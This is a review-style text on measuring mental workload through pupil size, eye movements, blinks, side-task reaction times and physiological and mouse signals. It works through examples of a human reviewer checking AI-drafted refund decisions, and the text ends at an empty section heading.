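Harder tasks usually demand more and also make people try harder, so a larger pupil could reflect either the demand or the effort. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen looked for ways to separate the two in studies of three mental skills: updating working memory, switching between tasks, and inhibiting automatic responses. Pupils generally widened more in the harder conditions for all three, though few studies tested switching. They reasoned that if the pupil reflects effort, a larger response to the same task should go with better performance.

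The best evidence comes from comparing the same person's responses. In one task, people had to look away from a target as soon as it appeared, and they did so faster when their pupils had widened more beforehand. Differences in age or eyesight between people can't explain this, because the same people produced both the fast and the slow responses.

Comparisons between people are less consistent. Rondeel, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2015), in *A closer look at cognitive control*, tested 35 people on several tasks. In one, people said whether each item matched the item two steps earlier, and those whose pupils widened more made fewer errors. In the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, those who slowed down most on conflicting words also showed the largest increases in pupil size. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen suggest that these people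 tried harder to make up for poor control but didn't succeed, or that the better performers needed less effort.

Both explanations are plausible, but together they can explain a large pupil whether performance is good or bad. Navon made a similar complaint about resources. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen propose a better test, which is to make a task so difficult that people give up. Demand would still be high but effort would fall, so a shrinking pupil would support the effort account.

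*Pupil dilation reflects effortful action invigoration in overcoming aversive Pavlovian biases* (2024) instead links dilation more closely to energising a slow, deliberate action than to mental effort itself. In some tasks, people press a button for one signal and hold back for another. Holding back takes mental effort, but their pupils widen less than when they press. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen are more cautious about such results, because the movement of pressing may itself widen the pupil. Under either explanation, it would be risky to compare pupil dilation between claims that a reviewer rejects by typing a paragraph and claims that she approves with one click.

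The choice of pupil measure matters too. In *Reward and Efficacy Modulate the Rate of Anticipatory Pupil Dilation*, Eayrs, Tobing and colleagues (2025) told people before each trial how much they could earn and how far the reward depended on doing well. This information changed how quickly the pupil widened as people prepared, but not its absolute size, so a researcher who looked only at average size would have missed the effect.

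### When a task exceeds capacity

In *Pupillary responses index cognitive resource limitations*, Granholm, Asarnow and colleagues (1996) asked 22 undergraduates to remember strings of 5, 9 and 13 digits. The students' pupils widened as the digits accumulated, stopped widening near the limit of what people can usually remember, and narrowed once there were more than nine digits. Other experiments broadly agree on this pattern but not on when the narrowing starts, which probably depends on whether the experimenter tells people to keep rehearsing. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen report that pupils in one study kept their size up to 13 digits, while in another they shrank below baseline under overload.

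This pattern is not limited to digits. Hope (1971), in *Pupillary size change as correlated with mental activity*, found that as multiplication problems got harder, pupil size increased for problems people got right and decreased for those they got wrong. Bend, Gödker and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index*, describe an experiment with the video game Pong in which pupils widened most at moderate difficulty. In another experiment they discuss, the pupil response rose and then fell as the task got harder, while NASA-TLX ratings rose steadily and performance declined steadily.

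A small pupil response can therefore mean that a task is easy or far too hard. Suppose a claim with three conditions to remember widens the reviewer's pupils by 0.20 mm and a claim with six widens them by 0.35 mm. A claim with twelve might produce 0.20 mm again, because she has stopped trying to hold everything in mind. Software that treated this as spare capacity would send her more work when she was already overloaded. Her ratings or her performance on planted errors could help distinguish the two cases.

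These declines fit the effort account better than the demand account, since the task didn't get easier. But they aren't conclusive, because someone who stops rehearsing most of the digits is in effect doing a smaller task.

### Recording and cleaning the data

Researchers now measure the pupil with a video eye tracker, which finds it in each camera image and estimates its size. De Winter and colleagues took 2,000 measurements a second. Their tracker gave sizes in arbitrary units, so they filmed printed circles of known diameter to convert the readings to millimetres.

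Blinks are the most common problem. During a blink, the tracker records a rapidly shrinking pupil, then nothing, then a rapidly growing one. Mathôt, Fabius and colleagues (2018), in *Safe and sensible preprocessing and baseline correction of pupil-size data*, recommend choosing two points before the blink and two after it, drawing a smooth curve through all four, and replacing the distorted stretch with the curve. Analysts also have to check how their tracker marks missing data, because some trackers record it as zero, which would badly distort an average if it were counted as a real measurement. A person's pupil diameter varies by a factor of at most about four, so any larger change must be an error.

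Even clean data contain a lot of random variation, because the pupil widens and narrows in waves as arousal changes. Researchers therefore line up many trials at the same event, such as the moment a problem appears, and average them. If the response varies randomly from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.20 mm, an average of 100 trials has a standard error of 0.02 mm. For the developer with twelve code changes, the standard error would be about 0.06 mm, which could easily hide a 0.05 mm difference between morning and afternoon. Her changes also differ in length and difficulty, so there is no obvious event to line them up at.

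### Baseline correction

Slow changes in pupil size make it hard to compare trials directly. Researchers therefore measure the pupil just before each trial and express what follows as a change from that baseline. If $b$ is the baseline and $p$ the later size, they can subtract or calculate a percentage:

$$\text{subtracted change} = p - b \qquad\qquad \text{percentage change} = 100 \times \frac{p - b}{b}$$

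The table applies both methods to invented measurements of one reviewer. In the last row, the tracker measured the baseline during a blink that the software didn't detect, and recorded 0.40 mm instead of 4.00 mm.

| Situation | Baseline (mm) | Later size (mm) | Subtracted change (mm) | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim room | 4.00 | 4.30 | 0.30 | 7.5% |
| Bright room | 3.00 | 3.30 | 0.30 | 10% |
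| Dim room, undetected blink | 0.40 | 4.30 | 3.90 | 975% |

Her pupils widened by the same amount in both rooms, but the response looks a third larger in the bright room when expressed as a percentage. According to Beatty, the size of the response in millimetres did not depend on the baseline in experiments, as long as the baseline was within a normal range. This favours subtracting the baseline, since equal effort should then produce equal differences. The pattern can't hold at the extremes, however, because a pupil that is already fully dilated can't widen further.

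Undetected blinks are another reason to subtract the baseline rather than calculate a percentage change. Suppose the reviewer completes 20 trials in the dim room and one of them has the faulty baseline. The average subtracted change rises from 0.30 to 0.48 mm, but the average percentage change rises from 7.5% to about 56%.

Mathôt and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 200 simulated trials, half of which had slightly larger pupils. When they added blinks to the baselines of two trials in the other half, dividing by the baseline reversed the apparent difference. Across thousands of simulated datasets with two such faulty baselines, division hid almost every real effect, while subtraction still detected medium and large ones. Subtraction also performed best when the baselines contained no blinks, although this comparison somewhat favoured it because the simulated effect was the same absolute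 size at every baseline.

Timing helps to reveal these errors. Mathôt and colleagues say that real effects on the pupil take at least 220 milliseconds to appear, while Bend and colleagues give 100 to 200, so a sharp rise immediately after the baseline is probably an artefact. Mathôt and colleagues also recommend plotting all the baselines and removing trials with unrealistically small ones. Researchers who want percentages can still divide by the average baseline across all trials. In the example, dividing both genuine changes by an average of 3.50 mm gives 8.6% for each.

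Subtraction has since become common practice and is the default in *PupEyes*, a software library from 2026. But it works only if the task doesn't affect the baseline. *Methods in cognitive pupillometry* advises measuring the baseline before the stimulus that triggers the response. This is easy in a laboratory, where people can look at a cross between trials, but harder when a reviewer goes straight from one claim to the next. If her pupils are still 0.15 mm wider from the last decision, a response of 0.30 mm will be recorded as 0.15 mm. A pause with a neutral screen would help, but would also give her a rest she doesn't normally get.

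### Light, gaze and other influences

Light is the most serious confound, and matching the average brightness of the screen isn't enough to remove it. De Winter and colleagues showed people photographs with the same average grey level, but pupil size still depended strongly on the brightness of the spot people were looking at. Their next experiment used thin line drawings instead. Oliva adjusted the colours of the letters and the background until they appeared equally bright.

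A developer's pupils shrink when she turns from a dark code editor to a white web page, perhaps just as she finds something difficult. The simplest remedy is to keep the room lighting steady and give every window the same colour scheme. Calculating the effect of light and subtracting it is less reliable because, as Steinhauer and Roecklein point out, mental activity can weaken the pupil's reaction to light. Experimenters can also read problems aloud. Klingner, Tversky and Hanrahan, in *Effects of Visual and Verbal Presentation on Cognitive Load*, found similar patterns of dilation for spoken and written tasks after controlling for visual influences. But reading aloud would change tasks such as code review too much.

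The direction of gaze affects measured pupil size because a round pupil appears oval to the camera when the eye turns away. In one set-up that Mathôt and colleagues describe, looking down increased the measured size by 10%, although the pupil itself may not have changed. For a 4.00 mm pupil, that is 0.40 mm, more than the whole response in the worked example. Reading from the top of a page to the bottom could therefore look like increasing effort.

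The best solution is to compare conditions in which people move their eyes in the same way. One study, for example, compared reading sentences with looking at strings in which every letter was a z. Where this isn't possible, a geometrical model of the eye, the camera and the screen can correct the error. This has worked well in tests with artificial pupils of fixed size. Mathôt and colleagues advise against estimating the correction from people's own pupils as they look around the screen, because looking up uncomfortably high may actually widen the pupil, and the correction would wrongly remove that change too.

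Emotion is harder to control for. Pleasant and unpleasant things both widen the pupil, and according to *Emotional Modulation of the Pupil Response in Psychopathy*, the strongest responses are to things that would normally require immediate action, such as threats. An abusive complaint could therefore widen a reviewer's pupils more than a difficult one. Bend and colleagues note that emotional effects tend to last longer and to shift the baseline, so subtracting the baseline removes the effect of a bad mood better than that of a sudden shock. Researchers can also spread upsetting material evenly across easy and hard claims, and ask people how agitated each claim made them.

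Age affects how much the pupil widens with effort, as well as its baseline size. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen describe a study in which people memorised a list and then searched for its items. Young people's pupils widened more during the search when the list was longer, but older people's did not. Subtracting the baseline can't correct for this difference, so it is safer to compare each reviewer with herself, or to compare groups of similar age.

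Bend and colleagues also list caffeine and sleep loss among the factors that alter pupil size. In both of de Winter and colleagues' experiments, however, pupil size did not differ significantly between people who had consumed caffeine in the previous two hours and those who hadn't. But the experiments didn't control the dose, and comparing different people could miss a change within one person. Researchers can ask participants to keep to their usual caffeine intake and test them at the same time of day.

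Lack of sleep is harder to handle, because fatigue may be what the researcher wants to measure. Subtracting the baseline removes slow changes that come with tiredness. This helps when comparing two claims, but it hides whether the reviewer has become more tired since nine o'clock. Researchers who want to make both comparisons should keep the original baselines and record how long people slept.

### Can software filter out the light?

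Some researchers have tried to avoid the lighting problem by analysing rapid fluctuations in the pupil instead of its overall size. According to *Workload assessment for mental arithmetic tasks using the task-evoked pupillary response*, Marshall reported in 2000 that she had found a way to filter out the pupil's reaction to light. She patented the method and called it the Index of Cognitive Activity. It uses a wavelet transform, which splits a signal into slower and faster components while keeping track of when each occurs. The index counts small, abrupt dilations, on the theory that mental effort produces more of them, whereas light mainly causes larger and smoother changes.

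Other researchers couldn't easily check or modify the method because it was proprietary. Duchowski and colleagues published an open alternative, the Index of Pupillary Activity, in 2018, and in 2020 they published a version that compares slow and fast oscillations. These indices depend on the pattern of fluctuations, so they should also be less sensitive to whether a person's pupils are generally large or small.

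The main weakness of this approach is that a filter separates changes by their speed, whatever their cause. A person reading a screen moves their eyes several times a second, often between light and dark areas, so light could also cause some fairly rapid changes. Poorly removed blinks could do the same. A rise in the index during hard arithmetic in a steadily lit room is therefore not enough to show that the index measures mental effort in someone reading a screen.

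A proper test of whether the index removes the effect of light would vary light and difficulty separately. Suppose the index is 6 for easy claims and 9 for hard ones in dim light. It should stay at about 6 and 9 in bright light, and when the screen keeps changing. If it dropped to 4 and 6 in bright light, it would still distinguish hard claims from easy ones, but a reviewer who switched on a lamp would appear to be working less hard.

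Even with the indices, researchers still need to control the lighting. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (Alsanousi and Prabhu, 2026), a review published more than 25 years after Marshall's report, concludes that eye-based measures are reliable only with controlled lighting and systematic baseline correction.

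## What do eye movements, blinks and reaction times to a side task show?

An eye tracker that measures the pupil also records where a person looks and when they blink. These measures depend much less on lighting than pupil size does, and they can show things that pupil size can't, such as whether a reviewer ever looked at the line with the error. Their main weakness is that more workload can raise or lower them, depending on what makes the task hard.

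### Fixations and saccades

When people read, their eyes rest on one spot (a fixation), then jump to the next (a saccade). Martinez-Marquez, Pingali and colleagues (2021) put a typical fixation at 180 to 300 milliseconds and a saccade at 10 to 100 milliseconds in *Application of Eye Tracking Technology in Aviation, Maritime, and Construction Industries*. People take in new information during fixations and very little during saccades. Adults reading English usually fixate for 200 to 250 milliseconds and jump seven to nine letters at a time, according to *Guiding the Gaze*.

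Fixation duration mostly reflects how long a person needs to process what they are looking at. Fixation rate, the number of fixations per minute, is nearly the inverse of fixation duration. If each saccade takes 30 milliseconds, fixations of 250 milliseconds give about 214 a minute and fixations of 300 milliseconds give about 182. In a driving study by Bend and colleagues, the two measures had a correlation of −0.89. A researcher who reports both longer fixations and fewer fixations is therefore reporting roughly the same finding twice.

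Saccade length depends heavily on where the next useful thing is. Researchers usually give it in degrees of visual angle (a thumb at arm's length covers about two). Peak saccade speed rises with length, so a fair comparison of speeds needs saccades of similar length. Speed tends to fall under high load, but Martinez-Marquez and colleagues also link it to lethargy, stress and fatigue, so slow saccades late in the day could have several causes.

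The average fixation duration also depends on the software's settings. Suppose the refund reviewer makes four fixations of 50, 200, 250 and 300 milliseconds. They average 200 milliseconds if the software counts all of them, but 250 if it ignores any under 80. Researchers have used minimums from 20 to 200 milliseconds, so averages from different studies are hard to compare. A few very long fixations also pull the average up. *Fixation duration and the learning process* gives typical medians of 200 to 250 milliseconds but means of 300 to 350.

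### Why harder work can lengthen or shorten fixations

When people read difficult text, they make longer fixations, more fixations, and more regressions, which are backward jumps to text they have already passed. Suppose the reviewer reads an easy 100-word complaint with 100 fixations of 250 milliseconds, and a confusing one with 140 fixations of 300 milliseconds. Including the saccades between fixations, the first takes 28 seconds and the second about 46. She makes more fixations on the confusing complaint but fewer per minute, so it is important to say whether a study counted total fixations or fixations per minute.

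Eye movements also seem to reflect effort when people read code. *EyeLayer* (2026), a paper on using human gaze patterns to help language models summarise code, treats fixations as a reliable sign of the effort of understanding it. However, poor reading skills can produce the same signs as difficult text. In *A Comparison of Eye Movement Measures across Reading Efficiency Quartile Groups*, the least efficient twelfth-graders made 34 regressions per 100 words and the most efficient made 10. A reviewer working in her second language may therefore appear to be checking harder claims than her colleagues.

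Studies of flight and driving often find the opposite. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (Tao, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from simulated flight and driving in which fixations got shorter as demands rose. But the 50 drivers in Bend and colleagues' simulator study had fixations about 12 milliseconds longer on complex stretches of road than on simple ones, and made about two fewer fixations a minute.

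Bend and colleagues explain such conflicts by separating perceptual load from cognitive load. When people have a lot to look at (perceptual load), they make short, frequent fixations, but when they have a lot to work out or remember (cognitive load), they look at each thing for longer. The best evidence they cite is an experiment by Liu and colleagues, who varied the two loads separately in a puzzle game and found this pattern.

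The explanation is plausible but easy to misuse. If a researcher calls the load cognitive whenever fixations lengthen and perceptual whenever they shorten, no result can count against the theory. Bend and colleagues come close to this when they infer that their questionnaire mainly reflected perceptual load, because drivers whose fixations lengthened more reported a smaller rise in workload (the correlation was −0.29). The study can't confirm this inference, since its complex roads raised both kinds of load at once.

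The refund reviewer's fixations should be shorter on a claim with six attachments and longer on one short rule with three exceptions. A claim with both could leave the average unchanged even though it is the hardest to review. The type of material also affects fixation length. In *Saccade length consistency during reading and shape-scanning*, people fixated for 219 milliseconds on average when reading and 232 when scanning rows of shapes, a difference about as large as that between Bend and colleagues' simple and complex roads. It is therefore safest to compare fixations within one kind of document, such as complaints with other complaints.

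Saccade length raises a similar problem. Tao and colleagues cite evidence that saccades get shorter during demanding air traffic control work and when people count tones, while Martinez-Marquez and colleagues report that saccades get longer as workload rises. People probably look around less when they are thinking hard, but have to make longer eye movements when the extra information is spread across a wide display.

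### Blinks

Adults blink about 12 times a minute for about a third of a second each, so their eyes are closed for roughly four seconds of every minute. People tend to hold back blinks when they might miss something. In Bend and colleagues' study, drivers blinked about 1.5 fewer times a minute on complex roads.

Work that directs attention inward often raises the blink rate. Bend and colleagues cite a study in which drivers blinked more when they had an extra listening task. Tiredness also raises the blink rate. Late in the afternoon, a dense order record might therefore lower a reviewer's blink rate while fatigue raises it, so the rate might not change overall. Blink duration helps to separate visual load from fatigue, because blinks tend to shorten under visual load and lengthen with drowsiness.

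Differences between people are far larger than these effects. In Bend and colleagues' models, differences between drivers accounted for about 90% of the variance in blink rate that the experimental conditions didn't explain, and the figures for fixations were similar. A rule such as "fewer than ten blinks a minute means overload" would mostly pick out people who rarely blink. Even one person's blink rate can change considerably within a few minutes, so a short recording is a poor baseline.

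### How predictable is the gaze?

Scanning entropy measures how unpredictably a person looks around. One common version, gaze transition entropy, starts by dividing the screen into areas. If $p_i$ is the share of looks that go to area $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the next look after area $i$ goes to area $j$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}$$

Suppose the reviewer's screen shows the complaint, the order record, the refund rules and the AI system's draft. If she always looks at them in the same order, the entropy is 0 bits, because an observer can predict each look with certainty from the one before. If her gaze is equally likely to move from any area to each of the other three, the entropy is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

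The evidence here also conflicts. Bend and colleagues describe a driving experiment in which another form of gaze entropy rose as difficulty increased, while Martinez-Marquez and colleagues cite a study in which people's scanning became less random as workload increased. A hard task can make people search around or fall back on a routine. Low entropy is also ambiguous because it can come from a careful reviewer following a fixed checklist or a careless one who looks at the amount, then the "approve" button, on every claim.

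### Focal and ambient viewing

Ambient viewing is looking around to find out what is where, with short fixations and long saccades. Focal viewing is examining something closely, with long fixations and short saccades. Krejtz, Çöltekin and colleagues (2017), in *Using Coefficient to Distinguish Ambient/Focal Visual Attention During Cartographic Tasks*, combine the two signs in one number, coefficient K. For each fixation,

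$$K_i = \frac{d_i-\mu_d}{\sigma_d} - \frac{a_{i+1}-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}$$

where $d_i$ is the duration of the fixation and $a_{i+1}$ is the length of the saccade that follows. The $\mu$s are the averages of durations and lengths, and the $\sigma$s are their standard deviations. K is the average of these values over a period. Positive values indicate focal viewing and negative values ambient viewing. (A sentence in the 2017 paper reverses the subtraction, which would swap the signs. The formula in *Social wayfinding in virtual reality* has the order that fits this reading.)

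Suppose the reviewer's fixations average 250 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 100, and her saccades average 4 degrees with a standard deviation of 3.

- She looks at a refund rule for 450 milliseconds, then moves 1 degree to the next phrase. Her fixation is 2 standard deviations above average and her saccade 1 below, so $K_i = 2 - (-1) = 3$.
- She glances at the draft for 150 milliseconds, then jumps 10 degrees to the order record. Her fixation is 1 standard deviation below average and her saccade 2 above, so $K_i = -1 - 2 = -3$.

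K has no absolute zero, because it always averages zero over the whole recording that supplied the means and standard deviations. It is useful for comparing parts of a session, or conditions that share the same means and standard deviations. Single fixations are also hard to classify. In *How central and peripheral vision influence focal and ambient processing*, focal fixations lasted on average only 12 milliseconds longer than ambient ones (282 against 270).

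Krejtz and colleagues tested K on students who used a street map or a satellite image of Barcelona. When the students had to find a location, their viewing went from ambient to focal. When they planned a route, it went from ambient to focal and back as they found the end points, followed the route and checked it. *Similarities and Differences Between Eye and Mouse Dynamics During Web Pages Exploration* reports an average K of −0.28 when people searched web pages for something and −0.01 when they looked at them freely.

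Ambient viewing should be common while a reviewer of AI output finds her way around a claim or compares the draft with the order record, and focal viewing while she works through a rule or a line of code. Long ambient stretches with no focal viewing could suggest skimming. But a high K doesn't show that she understands what she is looking at, and Krejtz and colleagues note that a shift towards focal viewing could mean the end of a search, an approaching decision or boredom.

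When someone reads, the long jump their eyes make back to the left at the end of each line lowers K, even though they are still reading closely, so a document with short lines will tend to look more ambient than one with long lines. K also changes with time since the start of a task. *Eye movement patterns in complex tasks* found that fixations lengthened and saccades shortened over the first three seconds after a new task began. A reviewer who switches between claims more often would have more of these ambient beginnings, even if she read each claim just as carefully.

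When a reviewer has several windows open, it may be better to use a version of K adapted for pilots. *Visual scanning strategies in the cockpit are modulated by pilots’ expertise* describes calculating K from dwells, the periods a pilot spends looking at one instrument, and the moves between instruments. Applied to windows, this method would leave out eye movements at line endings and show whether the reviewer stays with one document or keeps going back and forth between documents.

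### What the 2019 review counted

Tao and colleagues collected 91 experiments that compared physiological measures across levels of workload, mostly in aviation, driving and general laboratory tasks. For each measure, the table shows how many of the experiments that tested it found a statistically significant difference, and the usual direction of that difference in the examples Tao and colleagues give.

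| Measure | Significant results | Share | Usual change with more workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | 11 of 14 | 79% | Larger |
| Fixation duration | 8 of 11 | 73% | Shorter |
| Blink rate | 12 of 17 | 71% | Lower |
| Saccade speed | 5 of 7 | 71% | Slower |
| Blink duration | 7 of 12 | 58% | Shorter |
| Fixation rate | 3 of 6 | 50% | Higher |
| Heart rate | 25 of 36 | 69% | Higher |
| Skin conductance | 6 of 7 | 86% | Higher |

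The 79% for pupil diameter is the share of studies with a significant result, not its accuracy, and it doesn't show that pupil diameter works better than blink rate. One more pupil study without a significant result would lower the share to 73%. Blink rate distinguished workload levels in all five nuclear-power studies but only four of the eight aviation studies, so the total depends partly on the mix of tasks.

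The counts also don't show how large the differences were. An effect of a given size is more likely to be significant in a larger sample, and half of the studies had 16 participants or fewer. Suppose that workload changes a measure by an average of half the standard deviation of people's individual changes. A standard test would detect this in about 46% of experiments with 16 people and 98% of experiments with 64. A count of significant results would therefore make the same measure look much better in a field that runs larger experiments. Tao and colleagues didn't combine the effect sizes in a meta-analysis because they considered the studies too different.

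Another problem is that they counted any significant change as a success, regardless of direction. A study that found longer fixations and one that found shorter fixations would both count as support for fixation duration as a measure of workload. But a manager who knew only that a reviewer's fixations had lengthened couldn't tell whether her workload had risen or fallen.

Finally, researchers are less likely to write up experiments that find no effect, and journals are less likely to publish them. Tao and colleagues included non-significant results, which they think makes their review less biased than earlier ones. But they searched only peer-reviewed journals, so they couldn't count results that were never published there. If five unpublished pupil studies had found no difference, the true share of studies that found one would be 11 of 19, or 58%. Researchers can also test six measures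 and report only the four that showed an effect.

### The detection-response task

A side task measures workload by asking how much capacity the main task leaves over. The best-standardised example is the detection-response task, which ISO 17488 sets out for studies of drivers. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, describe the procedure:

1. The person gets a simple signal every 3 to 5 seconds, at random intervals so that they can't anticipate it. The standard covers a light or a small vibration motor, usually near the collarbone, and some researchers use a tone.
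2. They press a button attached to a finger as soon as they notice it.
3. The experimenter counts presses between 100 and 2,500 milliseconds after the signal. A faster press can't be a genuine response, and a slower one counts as a miss.
4. The experimenter calculates the average response time and the hit rate, the share of signals that the person answered in time.
5. The person does the side task both with and without the work under study, and the difference indicates how much that work demands.

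The reasoning follows Kahneman's idea of limited capacity. If checking a claim takes up most of the reviewer's capacity, she has less left to notice the vibration and respond, so she presses the button later or not at all. The measure works only if she puts checking the claim first. If she concentrates on the button instead, her responses will stay fast while her review suffers.

The theory has less support than the method's popularity suggests. Castro, Strayer and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Workload Measurement and Modeling Under Divided Attention*, note that response times correlate well with driving outcomes, but that researchers have done little to test whether limited capacity is the reason. A reviewer could also respond slowly because she is typing and has to free a finger. Similarly, a light is a poor signal for someone who is reading, because she is already using her eyes. A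 vibration or a tone should work better.

Misses don't enter the average reaction time, so the average could fall if rising workload turns the slowest responses into misses. Researchers should therefore report the hit rate as well. Reaction times also don't measure workload in fixed units. If a reviewer responds in 400 milliseconds when she has nothing else to do, 480 on easy claims and 560 on hard ones, the hard claims slow her twice as much as the easy ones and leave her less spare capacity, but they aren't necessarily twice as demanding.

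A claim that takes 90 seconds allows only about 22 signals. If her response times vary with a standard deviation of 150 milliseconds, the average for one claim has a standard error of about 32 milliseconds. For the average over 30 claims, the standard error falls to about 6 milliseconds. The task is therefore much better for comparing a set of easy claims with a set of hard ones than for ranking individual claims.

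The side task itself adds to people's workload. Biondi, Balasingam and Ayare (2021), in *On the Cost of Detection Response Task Performance on Cognitive Load*, gave 28 people memory tasks of varying difficulty, with and without the side task. Adding the side task widened participants' pupils about as much as moving from a low-load condition to a demanding task that required them to keep track of items from two steps earlier, and they reported a higher workload. Stojmenova and Sodnik found no significant change in pupil size when drivers did the side task in a simulator, but the drivers' acceleration varied more and they took longer on an additional memory task.

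The two results on pupil size may differ because the drivers were already busy, or because a real effect went undetected. Either way, the side task can change the work it is meant to measure. A reviewer near her limit might miss an error because she was attending to the button. Researchers can check for this by omitting the side task for a random half of the claims, then comparing her review times and the number of planted errors she finds with and without it.

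### Overloaded or bored?

Slow responses can mean that a person's workload is either high or low. Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, points out that people also respond slowly when they have too little to do and their attention drifts. Slow responses are especially hard to interpret in people who supervise automation, because it may relieve them of work or add the burden of watching it. Several teams have found that drivers respond more slowly in partly automated cars. Some, including Biondi's, took this as a sign of low workload and reduced vigilance, and others as a sign of high workload.

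The refund reviewer who approves every draft after a glance should therefore press the button quickly only while she is alert. If the routine makes her drowsy, she could respond as slowly as a colleague who is struggling with a difficult claim.

Biondi recommends combining the detection-response task with other measures. For example, slow responses together with long blinks and a slow heart rate would suggest drowsiness more than overload. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, an on-road study, used the task and heart recordings and found no difference between manual and partly automated driving. Its drivers answered about 95% or more of the signals, so the hit rate had little room to show an improvement.

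Researchers who mainly want to detect drowsiness can use the psychomotor vigilance task instead. People also respond quickly to a signal in this task, but they usually do it on its own for ten minutes. A reviewer could do it before and after a shift. The results would show whether she had become less alert, but not which claims had been the most demanding to review.

### Heart, skin, mouse and keyboard

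Heart rate tends to rise with workload, and heart rate variability tends to fall. Stojmenova and Sodnik cite a driving study in which heart rate responded even to an easy extra task, while heart rate variability responded only to harder ones. A heart sensor keeps working when the reviewer looks away from the screen or closes her eyes, but physical activity, such as a brisk walk, also raises heart rate.

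Skin conductance rises as sweat glands become active, which makes it useful for detecting arousal. Six of the seven studies in Tao and colleagues' review found that it distinguished workload levels. But the same glands also respond to stress and heat, and Stojmenova and Sodnik found no study that relied on skin conductance alone to measure drivers' cognitive load. It is most useful as a check on other measures. If an abusive complaint raises the reviewer's skin conductance but doesn't slow her responses to the side task, she may be upset but still have enough mental capacity for the work.

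In *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026) see continuous recording without interruption as an advantage of physiological sensors over questionnaires. Mouse and keyboard traces share that advantage and need no sensor. Researchers can look at how fast and directly the pointer moves, and at pauses and corrections in typing. Thorpe (2022) recorded the mouse movements of 65 people alongside the detection-response task, to explore whether these movements can help assess an interface's demands.

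These traces are hard to interpret because reading requires little movement. If the mouse stays still for 40 seconds, the reviewer may be thinking hard about a refund rule, or she may have left her desk. The traces are more useful for identifying reviews that can't have been thorough. A reviewer who opens a 600-word complaint and approves the claim 12 seconds later would have had to read at least 3,000 words a minute to finish it. If she never opened the order record, she can't have compared it with the draft. An eye tracker can extend this check to a single figure on the screen. If her gaze never came near the refund amount, she probably didn't check it, but people can also look straight at an error without noticing it.

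## How do the measures respond to time pressure?

Time pressure can make a reviewer work harder at each moment, as Kahneman predicted, but it also makes her spend less time on each claim. Many measures change with the length of a task even if effort stays the same, so an experiment that limits time has to separate the effect of effort from the effect of task length.

### A website task

In *Under Pressure*, Wals and Wichary (2022) varied the time pressure on people doing realistic tasks on a website. They wanted measures that track workload continuously, to complement questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX. Pupil size and coefficient K both responded to time pressure and varied with TLX scores. People's visual search also became more exploratory, which K measures as more ambient viewing.

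A hurried reviewer whose gaze jumps between the complaint, the order record and the draft may be comparing them or just skimming, so more exploration doesn't necessarily mean better checking. The shift could also come partly from the shorter task, because viewing tends to be ambient in the first few seconds. If this ambient phase lasts three seconds, it takes up a quarter of a 12-second task but half of a six-second one, so K would fall even if people looked at everything in the same way.

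### Easy and hard questions with a timer

*Physiological and Behavioral Modeling of Stress and Cognitive Load* (Liu, Chiossi and colleagues, LMU Munich, 2026) reports an experiment that varied time pressure and difficulty separately. The 29 participants answered 48 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and reasoning, some easy and some difficult. In every other block of six questions, a visible timer counted down from 15 seconds. After each question, participants rated its difficulty and how stressed they had felt.

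People reported more stress with the timer and more difficulty on the difficult questions, as intended. The timer cut the average response time from 13.5 to 10.4 seconds on easy questions and from 17.1 to 12.0 seconds on difficult ones. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 69% to 68% on easy questions and from 52% to 51% on difficult ones. In *Influence of Time Pressure on Successive Visual Searches*, Cambronero-Delgadillo, Körner and colleagues also found that people could stay accurate under time pressure, at least in the first of two searches for a T among Ls.

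These results do not fit the time-ratio model well. The timer lowered accuracy by one percentage point on both easy and difficult questions, and none of the 12 signals showed a significant interaction between timer and difficulty. If the untimed averages show how much time people needed, the ratio was 90% for easy questions and 114% for difficult ones, so the model predicts more harm on the difficult ones. The most likely explanation is that people take longer than they need when they have no timer, which makes untimed averages a poor estimate of the time a task requires.

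The table shows which signals changed significantly with the timer, with difficulty, and with people's own ratings. A dash means no significant change.

| Signal | Timer | Difficult question | Higher rated stress | Higher rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil widening | – | – | Larger | – |
| Average skin conductance | Higher | – | Higher | Lower |
| Brief peaks in skin conductance | Fewer | More | – | More |
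| Blinks | Fewer | More | – | More |
| Time with the mouse at rest | Shorter | Longer | – | Longer |
| Distance the mouse moved | Longer | Longer | – | Longer |
| Vertical reversals of the mouse | – | More | More | More |
| Heart rate and its variability | – | – | – | – |

Several of these signals are totals for each question, so they should fall when people spend less time on each question. The timer cut that time by about 27% on average. In Liu and colleagues' model, it reduced the number of skin-conductance peaks by less than a fifth, so peaks per second probably rose. A researcher who reported only the totals would conclude that the timer reduced sweat-gland activity. The timer reduced blinks by about a third or more, so blinks per second probably fell. People may have blinked more on difficult questions only because those questions took longer.

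Neither the timer (p = 0.56) nor difficulty (p = 0.96) had a detectable effect on how much people's pupils widened, but their pupils widened more on questions they rated as more stressful (p = 0.003). Some people felt stressed by easy questions with the timer and relaxed on difficult ones without it. Liu and colleagues explain this with appraisal theory, which holds that stress depends on how people judge the demands against their own resources. For example, a history enthusiast with ten seconds left on a "difficult" history question may not feel much pressure.

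They also trained programs to sort questions into four categories, from "relaxed and easy" to "stressed and difficult". The best program was right 52% of the time when the categories came from people's ratings and 45% when they came from the experimental conditions, compared with 25% for random guessing. For people it had no data on, its accuracy fell to 46% and 35%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the signals follow people's experience more closely than the design of the task. This is doubtful, because ratings don't divide questions into equal groups. If people rated half of the questions relaxed and easy, a program that always gave that answer would be right 50% of the time without any sensor data. Macro F1, a score that gives each category equal weight, reduces this problem, and the best program scored 0.35 both with labels based on ratings and with labels based on task design. Predicting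 ratings was also easier because Liu and colleagues left out questions that people had rated as neutral.

### When hurried trials are shorter

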